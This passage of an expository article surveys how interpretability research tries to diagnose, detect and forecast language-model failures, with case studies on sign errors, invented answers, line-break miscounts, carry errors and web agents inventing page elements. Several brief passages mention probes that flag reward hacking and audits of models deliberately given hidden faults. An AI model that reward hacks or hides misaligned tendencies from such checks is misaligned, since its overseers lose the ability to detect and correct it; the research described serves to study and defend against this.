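# Predicting the failures of large language models from their internal workings

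## What it means to predict a failure from inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers choose the network's structure and training data, and an automatic procedure then sets its weights, the billions of numbers its output depends on. No person writes those numbers, so when the model gives a wrong answer, there is no line of code to look up. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network computes by studying its weights and the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. Those who work in a branch of the field called mechanistic interpretability try to recover the actual steps of the computation, roughly as an engineer reverse-engineers a program without its source code. If they succeed, people should be able to predict some of a model's failures before anyone has seen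 them.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, traced one small failure in detail. They asked Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights, for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. A determinant is a single number, and the textbook method for a matrix of this size alternately adds and subtracts four products. The model computed the products and summed them correctly, but it put a minus in front of the third product instead of a plus. This changed that term from −120 to +120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

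An engineer responsible for this model would want to know why it wrote that minus sign and which untried matrices will lead it to make the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues ran Qwen on 675 such problems, and it got 542 wrong. Their screening, which used automatic judges and had people review the doubtful cases, found that 233 of those answers were wrong only because of a sign error. With these results alone, the engineer would still have to guess whether Qwen will make a sign error on a new problem.

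Finding the cause of a failure does not show how far the failure extends. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8. The model made this error every time when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, and never when it had a plainer layout ending in "Answer:". Sandoval found an internal edit that stopped the error, and the reverse edit caused it, which is strong evidence about the cause. Sandoval then tested four other pairs of decimals. The model compared three of them correctly in both layouts (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25), so generalising from 9.8 and 9.11 would have given a wrong prediction for 8.7 and 8.12. It failed on the fourth pair, 10.9 and 10.11, in the question-and-answer layout, and the edit did not fix that error. Each error rate comes from a thousand trials, but these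 repeat one question with the randomness switched off, so they do not show whether the error extends to other numbers.

### What is inside, and how researchers read it

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that process the text in turn (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). For each token the model carries along a list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at one token after layer $\ell$,

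$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and $m_\ell$ from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

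Since the residual stream is a running sum, a researcher can calculate how much each layer added to a particular logit. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the difference between the logit of the sign the model wrote and the logit of the opposite sign. In all five models they analyzed this way, MLPs in the last quarter of the network contributed most of the difference.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept or property of the text. If $d$ is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product $h \cdot d$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how Anthropic, the company he co-founded, amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

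Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, at strength 1, the dot product of the activation with each of the other two directions is cos 120°, or −0.5, although neither of those features is present. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are far more of them. As a result, most single neurons are hard to interpret. Amodei describes the majority as responding to an incoherent mix of words and concepts.

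Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

with a very large stock of directions $d_i$ and only a few weights $f_i$ above zero for any one token. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, then the absence of some worrying feature from an SAE's stock is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

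A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, which, together with a feature for "capital", activates one for Austin. Researchers need to test a proposed circuit, and one measure is its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they disable everything outside it.

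Disabling a part in this way is called ablation. It replaces some of the activations with neutral or borrowed values, often an average over many texts. Agarwal and colleagues found that ablating any one of the layers that wrote the sign in Qwen had little effect. Ablating five together cut the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 2.52 logits, which divides its odds against the right sign by about twelve. The layers compensate for one another, so someone testing them one at a time would have concluded that none of them did anything.

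Activation patching, the method Sandoval used, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Copying the output of the attention heads at layer 10 from a run that answered correctly into a run that failed produced the right answer, and the reverse copy produced the error. The choice of activations matters a great deal, since patching whole layers between the same two runs produced strings of slashes and colons.

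A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one that predicts wrong answers, a researcher records the activation $h$ at the last token of many questions, labels each question by whether the model went on to answer it correctly, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for failures. Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of these methods, that an accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe has found. This is a problem for explaining failures, but not for forecasting them unless the inputs change. A probe that relies on a correlate of failure, such as the length of the question, may stop working on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to fit it.

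### Diagnosis, detection and forecast

Diagnosis means explaining a failure that has occurred, detection means noticing one under way, and forecasting means predicting one that has not begun. Interpretability researchers want to do all three. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs the field to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it as it happens, and to anticipate how training will shape later models. But success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another, and treating them as a single skill causes a good deal of confusion.

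In studying sign errors, for example, Agarwal and colleagues found that the layers that write wrong signs also write right ones, in the same roles and, with one exception, at about the same depth. When they subtracted the "minus" direction from those layers in Llama-3.3-70B, many wrong minuses turned into pluses, but so did 131 of 138 correct minuses on determinants. They had diagnosed where minuses come from but had not found anything that distinguishes a wrong minus from a right one. They also registered 29 predictions before looking at fresh data, and 23 came true. Those predictions were about where the sign would form and how interventions would affect it, and none were about which matrices a model would fail on.

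Detection comes closer to a forecast, and the two can be hard to tell apart. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that flag reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward for a task by cheating. The probes work in real time, so an operator could stop the run, but only after the cheating has started. They don't predict which future tasks the model will cheat on.

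Forecasts differ in how far ahead they look. The nearest target is the answer the model is about to write. A probe can read the activations after the question and before the first token of the answer, and how much warning it can give depends on when the error forms. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at every layer into token scores as though that layer were the last. The wrong sign's lead over the correct one stayed near or below zero through the middle of the network and rose steeply only past three quarters of the depth. Taken at face value, this leaves a fraction of one token's processing in which to detect the error. But the result may underestimate the available warning, because the logit lens registers only what already has the form of a preference between next tokens. Earlier activations could carry other evidence of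 trouble, such as that the problem is hard.

A more ambitious prediction covers a whole class of inputs that nobody has run, such as pairs of decimals in a question-and-answer layout or matrices with many negative entries. This is harder than probing, which requires the model to process each input first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives learned shortcuts as a case where it might work. If a researcher finds from a network's internals that it relies on an accidental regularity in its training data, the researcher can expect failures wherever that regularity breaks. A practical obstacle is that most mechanistic work, as the paper notes, concerns a single next-token prediction, whereas a full worked solution in the sign-error study runs to a thousand tokens or more.

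A prediction can also be about the same model after further training. In Qwen, one layer pushes towards a minus sign whether or not minus is correct, and it already did so in the base model, before the training that turned the model into a chat assistant. Someone who had examined the base model could have guessed that the assistant would lean towards minus signs. There is no evidence that anyone did, and Agarwal and colleagues compared the two versions only afterwards, on a small set of texts.

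The most ambitious generalization is from one model to a larger one, where even observing the internal workings takes a lot of computing power. Agarwal and colleagues could identify the layers at which the signs became fixed in a 675-billion-weight Mistral model, but the interventions would have required too much computing power. Separate evidence is needed on whether internal methods stay accurate as models grow.

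### How to score a prediction

A probe or other detector gives each answer a score, higher for greater risk of failure. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every failure scores higher than every success.

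The AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so it is handy for comparing methods but rather misleading about how useful they are in practice. Anyone using a detector has to pick a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and then deal with the alarms. The measure that matters then is precision, the share of alarms that are right.

Take a model that fails on 2% of its answers, and a detector that catches 80% of the failures while raising false alarms on 5% of the successes. Over 10,000 answers:

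| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Answer is right | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 alarms 160 are right, a precision of about 25%. If the detector outputs nothing but "alarm" or "no alarm", its AUROC is 0.875 (counting ties as half), which sounds a good deal better than being wrong three times out of four. In general, with failure rate $p$, catch rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

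$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

and when $p$ is small the false alarms swamp the rest. To bring precision up to one half in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

The same detector's precision can vary widely depending on how often the model fails. Qwen failed on 80% of the determinants that Agarwal and colleagues gave it, and Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, failed on 12%. A detector with the catch rate and false-alarm rate above would have a precision of 98% on Qwen and 69% on Gemma. Serious failures in deployed models are presumably much rarer than wrong determinants, so the 2% example is, if anything, optimistic.

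A good score from a method that reads the model's internals also has to be compared with the score from output confidence, the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes. Anyone with access to the logits can get this with almost no extra computation. If confidence alone separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, a probe that reaches 0.80 on the same answers has not shown that reading the internals was worth the extra work.

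There may well be room to do better than a confidence threshold. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model from Microsoft, wrote the wrong sign on a determinant, that sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits over the right one. A lead of $x$ logits makes the written token $e^x$ times as probable as its rival, so the wrong sign was typically about fifty million times as probable as the right one. No sensible confidence threshold would catch such an error unless correct signs have even larger leads.

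Simple facts about the input can also predict failures, so they are an alternative to predictions from a model's internals. LinAlg-Bench, the earlier benchmark from which the determinant study grew, collected 2,200 answers from ten models at each matrix size. Sign errors accounted for 33 of them at 3×3 and 123 at 4×4. These counts support a rough forecast that larger matrices will produce more sign errors, at least up to a point, without access to the models' activations.

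### What researchers hope for

Amodei's essay contains the best-known statement of the ambition. He argues that because people do not understand models' internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. He wants a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to deceive, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and general cognitive weaknesses. He gives Anthropic's goal as reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Elsewhere in the essay he is more cautious, betting strongly that the field will have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He writes mostly about diagnosis and detection, but finding a tendency to deceive before release would also be a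 forecast, because a tendency concerns what the model will do on inputs it has not yet received.

The evidence he could offer at the time was an exercise in which a red team planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Researchers call a deliberately faulty model a model organism. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set October 2026 as the target for alignment assessments that draw on interpretability findings and use intentionally misaligned models to check the methods. It is unclear how much weight a release decision should put on such findings.

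Sharkey and colleagues build prediction into their definition of the field. To them, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. They consider prediction harder and more desirable than monitoring, and call accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding the internals. That seems too strong, given what can be predicted from matrix size and output confidence without looking inside the model. The claim is more plausible for rare failures with no past cases to extrapolate from.

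The boldest claim Sharkey and colleagues discuss is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. A more modest claim is that a model probably cannot explain how to build a bioweapon, because a list of all its components includes none that concern bioweapons. Both claims need a nearly complete inventory of the model's components, which 30 million features out of a possible billion do not provide. Researchers are even further from proving mathematically how a model will behave on every input in a given distribution. Sharkey and colleagues could cite proven accuracy bounds, but researchers had obtained these with great difficulty and only for a one-layer transformer on an artificial task.

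Two of the leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of the model's mechanisms to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work still includes anticipating the effects of training.

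Commercial claims go further than this. On its product page, *Large Language Models*, Goodfire promises customers that they can "predict how your model will fail before deployment, not after." The results listed beneath the promise are a 58% cut in hallucinations, which the company got by using probes as a training signal for Google's Gemma 3 12B, and a 63% cut in a harmful behaviour, which it got by removing the training examples that probes had traced as the cause. These repairs are useful if they hold up, but neither figure measures how often predictions about untested inputs came true.

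## Case studies that trace a known failure to its mechanism

A case study explains a failure that has already been found. It is evidence that failures can be predicted only if the researchers use the mechanism to identify untried inputs on which the model should fail, and the model does fail on them. Many case studies skip this test, or do it so informally that it is hard to tell how much the mechanism contributed to the prediction.

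### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt, with arrows for the effect of each feature on later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs.

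They begin by training a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it takes what goes into an MLP and uses features to imitate what comes out. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

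$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where the matrix $W^{k \to \ell}$ converts feature strengths at layer $k$ into a contribution at layer $\ell$. Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best copy predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original MLPs, and freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original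 run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, though possibly by different steps.

With these parts frozen, the input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight of its connection to $t$. Each term is one arrow. If two features with strengths 2 and 1 connect to a third with weights 0.5 and −3, they contribute +1 and −3, and the third stays off. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic pruning step removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

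This method yields only a hypothesis about the copy. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. Even when the test succeeds, nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

### Invented answers about familiar names

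Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport that Michael Batkin plays, and it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a question in the chat format, it generated an apology stating that it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" promote refusal, and they receive input from features that are active on any prompt in chat format. Refusal therefore appears to be the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it.

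The same question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball". The features for Jordan activate features for "known entity" and "known answer", which suppress the "can't answer" group. Amplifying the "known" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But amplifying the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work had to be much larger than the features' natural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

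The researchers wanted to explain a natural failure involving academic papers. When they asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, it declined to name one. The sports prompts suggested that Haiku answered about Karpathy because his name activates the "known" features, even though the model cannot name a paper of his. Several of those features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough led to a refusal.

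This counts as a correct prediction about the model's internals, since a mechanism from questions about sport also held for a question about papers. It did not forecast a failure, because the researchers had already seen the wrong answer. The mechanism implies that Haiku will invent answers when a name is famous and the fact is obscure. The case study does not test this forecast on new names, so we don't know how often it would be right.

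The forecast also may not carry over to other models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 he had made up. Before the first token of the answer, the activations separated famous names from made-up ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94. If familiarity controlled refusal as it does in Haiku, the models should have declined to describe the made-up athletes. Instead, they gave only two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers across all three groups. Familiarity with a name did not guarantee a correct answer either. The largest model was right in all five attempts for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes under a strict grader, and for 33 under a lenient one.

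These models represent familiarity, but that representation has almost no connection to refusal. This does not contradict the findings about Haiku, which Anthropic trained to decline such questions. But anyone who wants to predict fabrications in a new model has to check first whether the model has the circuit.

### A miscount from two stray characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) went further and used a mechanism to cause a failure they had not seen before. They studied how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out how many characters are left on the line and whether the next word will fit, although its input is tokens of varying length. In their main example, the line so far has 42 characters, the limit is about 50, and the next word is "aluminum". Haiku correctly predicts a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

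The computation starts in the first two layers, where several attention heads estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. The model stores the result as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream, somewhat like a helix. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and the next between about 45 and 65.

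At each line break the model stores the width of the finished line on a similar curve. Later attention heads compare this width with the current line's character count. Each head in effect rotates one curve against the other so that a count of $i$ best matches a width slightly greater than $i$, and the head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The curves are useful because multiplying two plain magnitudes would give a number that rose steadily, with nothing to mark the approaching edge. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

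Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. To check that the model uses the character count, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one. This changed whether the model broke the line.

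Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one instead attended to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break. The insertion also misled the model when they asked it outright to compare the lengths of two texts.

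To test whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted it much more, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

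Of the case studies here, this comes closest to a true forecast. Haiku's ordinary line-breaking gives no reason to suspect "@@", and the researchers arrived at it by studying attention heads. But they named only that one string in advance and found the other harmful ones by trying all 180. A stronger test would have ranked the strings by a measurement of the heads and published the ranking before running the prompts. The experiment also does not show how often such miscounts occur in real documents.

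Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The model does not store the character count along a straight line, even though a linear probe can predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect).

Knowing the shape of the curve also doesn't let an engineer predict how accurate a model will be. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports training a model to match an idealised helix. The fit improved from an $R^2$ of 0.69 to 0.93, but the average error in placing line breaks was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a version trained directly on the task.

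### Sums with a long carry

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a much smaller transformer, with one layer and three attention heads, to add two five-digit numbers, and worked out most of its method. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must compute whether a column will receive a carry before it writes any of the digits further right.

The model computes each digit of the answer from only three columns, the digit's own and the two to its right. It adds the two digits in the first of these, then adds 1 if the next column to the right sums to 10 or more. If that column sums to exactly 9, the model adds 1 only if the column after it sums to at least 10.

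This is enough for 45 + 55, where the tens sum to 9 and the units to 10, so that the hundreds digit correctly becomes 1. It fails on 445 + 555:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the column alone | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct digit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit under the model's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the thousands digit, the rule checks the hundreds and then the tens, which both sum to 9, and stops before the units, so it misses a carry that starts there. If all digits are random, two given columns both sum to 9 1% of the time and the units produce a carry 45% of the time, so this error affects about one sum in 220. A test of a few dozen random sums would probably miss it.

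Quirke and Barez write that their analysis predicted the model's failure on long carries and that experiments then confirmed it. The model did perform badly on them, but it is unclear how much of the prediction came from its internals. By their account, they sorted the training problems by type of carry and saw the poor results on long ones before they had worked out what each head does. One can also guess without looking inside that a small model writing from left to right will have trouble with long carries. Knowing the mechanism adds the exact place where the trouble starts.

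The diagnosis has held up fairly well. Quirke and Barez trained a second model with a different random starting point, a different training algorithm and a slightly different answer format, and it had the same weakness. If the model fails because it has no room for a longer look-back, more training should not help, but a larger network might. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports experiments on both. Extra examples of long carries made training faster but did not reduce the final error, and neither did adding heads to a single layer. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each.

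Larger language models seem to have a similar limitation. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models from the Mistral and Gemma families behave as though they estimate a carry by looking only at the next column to the right. When two numbers are added, this leaves the carry uncertain only if that column sums to 9. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and nine different column sums leave it uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, for example, the tens sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the units, and a model using this rule would in effect choose between them at random.

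Under this rule, a model should get the first digit right 97% of the time with two numbers and 88% with four. The paper finds that the rule accounts for the drop in the models' accuracy as the count of numbers grows. An engineer could use this forecast because it covers a whole class of inputs and gives an expected error rate. However, it describes the models' behaviour, and anyone can test it without access to their activations.

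### Web agents that use page elements that do not exist

An agent is a model that repeatedly receives a description of its surroundings, writes an action and sees the result. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, carry out tasks on live websites. At every step, the prompt contained a list of the available actions and an instruction to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions the model wrote over 300 episodes, 32.6% were not on the list.

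In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site. It tried to type into a search box that was not in the list of page elements, when it could have clicked on "Shop". In most cases where the model invented an element, it similarly chose a reasonable strategy, such as searching, and named the element it would need. The logit lens showed generic labels such as "Search" and "Find" becoming the top predictions in the last quarter of the network, sometimes after the Chinese word for "search".

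A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They took the direction from a probe at layer 17 and added it at the point where the model starts to name the page element. This turned 85.4% of the invented actions into valid ones, but also turned 7.0% of the valid actions into invented ones. At those rates, the overall share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%.

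That is a large effect, but an action counts as "valid" if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. The sample also seems to have been small, since the reported percentages fit a test on 41 invented actions, of which steering corrected 35. The steering also has to be the right strength. At twice the best strength, it corrected none of the invented actions and spoiled 97% of the valid ones.

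Attempts to trace the failure to particular components did much worse. The best of several dozen combinations, which tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24, corrected 8.9% of the inventions. Disturbing single components could cause errors, but these did not resemble the natural inventions, which are sensible names for things that are not on the page. Amplifying the MLP at layer 15, for example, produced strings of nonsense.

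Aghzal and colleagues argue that circuit discovery assumes a few components and a few places in the input are responsible for a behaviour, and that agents violate this assumption. In a classic experiment on factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, so it is obvious which words matter. The web agent's list of actions clearly matters too, but it is long, and patching did not reveal which of its properties leads the model to invent an action. The model also gets its information from different places at different steps. When the researchers scrambled the list, the model often still produced a valid action that it had used earlier, because it could copy the action from the record of its previous steps.

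Activation patching also needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, like the two prompt layouts in Sandoval's study of decimals, but an agent's successes and failures come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the action the model had chosen and rerunning the step, but this led to an invention in only 38% of cases. After one more step, the original and altered runs chose the same action just 28% of the time and were often on quite different pages, so there was no sensible way to copy activations between them.

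The probe's success at the end of the prompt suggests that the model is partly committed to making something up well before it names the missing element, perhaps because of what happened in earlier steps. This casts doubt on a further assumption, that a decision forms at about the point where the error appears. Someone who examines only the token where the error appears would miss the earlier commitment.

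Methods that look for features also have problems. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON (a standard format for structured data), the steering direction corrected 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%. The probes also became much less accurate, evidently because they had partly learned the layout. An SAE with 131,072 features did not help, because most of the features that best distinguished invented from valid actions promoted unrelated tokens. The researchers suspect that SAEs trained on ordinary text lack features for concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment.

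The probe made correct predictions on episodes it had not seen in training, but the search for a mechanism did not lead to any correct predictions. An engineer could use the probe to raise an alarm on the next page if the prompt format stays the same, but still could not predict which kinds of website will cause the most inventions.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. The estimate of a quarter is informal and covers prompts the researchers chose, many of which the model answered correctly, so it doesn't measure the share of failures that the method can explain, let alone predict.

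Even so, it shows that a negative result would give little reassurance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that tracing finds such a mechanism a quarter of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If tracing finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is present falls only to 43%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that if their current methods find no problems, people should change their minds only modestly.

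*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) came closer to measuring a success rate. Tan, Zhang and colleagues collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks and looked for the earliest token at which each answer went wrong. They kept a case only if they could find another token that put the model back on a correct path, and if the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the words of the prompt and, where necessary, through the layers.

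| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. On three of the benchmarks, researchers judged that the contributions of the words in the prompt were enough to explain most of the clean cases. On MATH, a substantial fraction remained unexplained even after tracing through the layers. This procedure therefore yielded explanations for at most about a fifth of the failures. Looser rules would admit more cases, but many failures build up over a chain of reasoning and have no single wrong token to trace.

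The explanations also do not yet predict failures. The most common explanation was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. This identifies what went wrong in that answer, but not which word the model will underweight in the next prompt.

A good case study can establish that a mechanism exists in one model, on the prompts tested. The "@@" experiment shows that such a mechanism can sometimes reveal a failure nobody had noticed. To know how often this works, one would need to count the failed attempts, which researchers rarely publish. Aghzal and colleagues are an exception. Gurnee and colleagues mention their unsuccessful start with probes and patching, but they later succeeded by other means and would probably not have published a paper otherwise.

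## Do circuits found on correct answers explain the wrong ones?

Researchers find most published circuits by choosing a task that a model does well, identifying the parts responsible, and presenting them as the mechanism. If a circuit is the mechanism, it should also fail where the model fails, and an engineer could study it to learn which inputs cause errors. Researchers did not test this systematically until 2026, and most of the circuits they tested did badly at matching the model's failures.

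Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" and should continue with "Sara". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the circuit finds all the names so far, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "Courtney" is a repeat. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here Courtney), carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from Courtney, so they copy "Sara" to the output.

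### The usual test of a circuit

The usual test is faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a score averaged over many prompts, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. $m(M)$ is the score of the intact model, $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. The same paper also tests completeness by checking whether ablating only the circuit lowers the score about as much as ablating the whole model.

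A circuit can get a high faithfulness score while leaving out the causes of error. The score is an average, so errors hardly affect it on tasks where the model rarely makes them. It also rises whenever the model favours the right answer more strongly over the wrong one. Removing whatever pushes the model towards a wrong answer therefore raises the score, which can even exceed 1.

A circuit that matches a model's correct answers can leave out the cause of its errors, as a toy model adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. The input is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A matches the model on every input, and so does a circuit containing only B. The paper's version has no flaw, but suppose that on a few odd inputs A turns on although the input is 0. The model then wrongly outputs 1.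 The circuit containing only B still matches the model on all the other inputs, but it correctly outputs 0 on these because it does not contain the flaw.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

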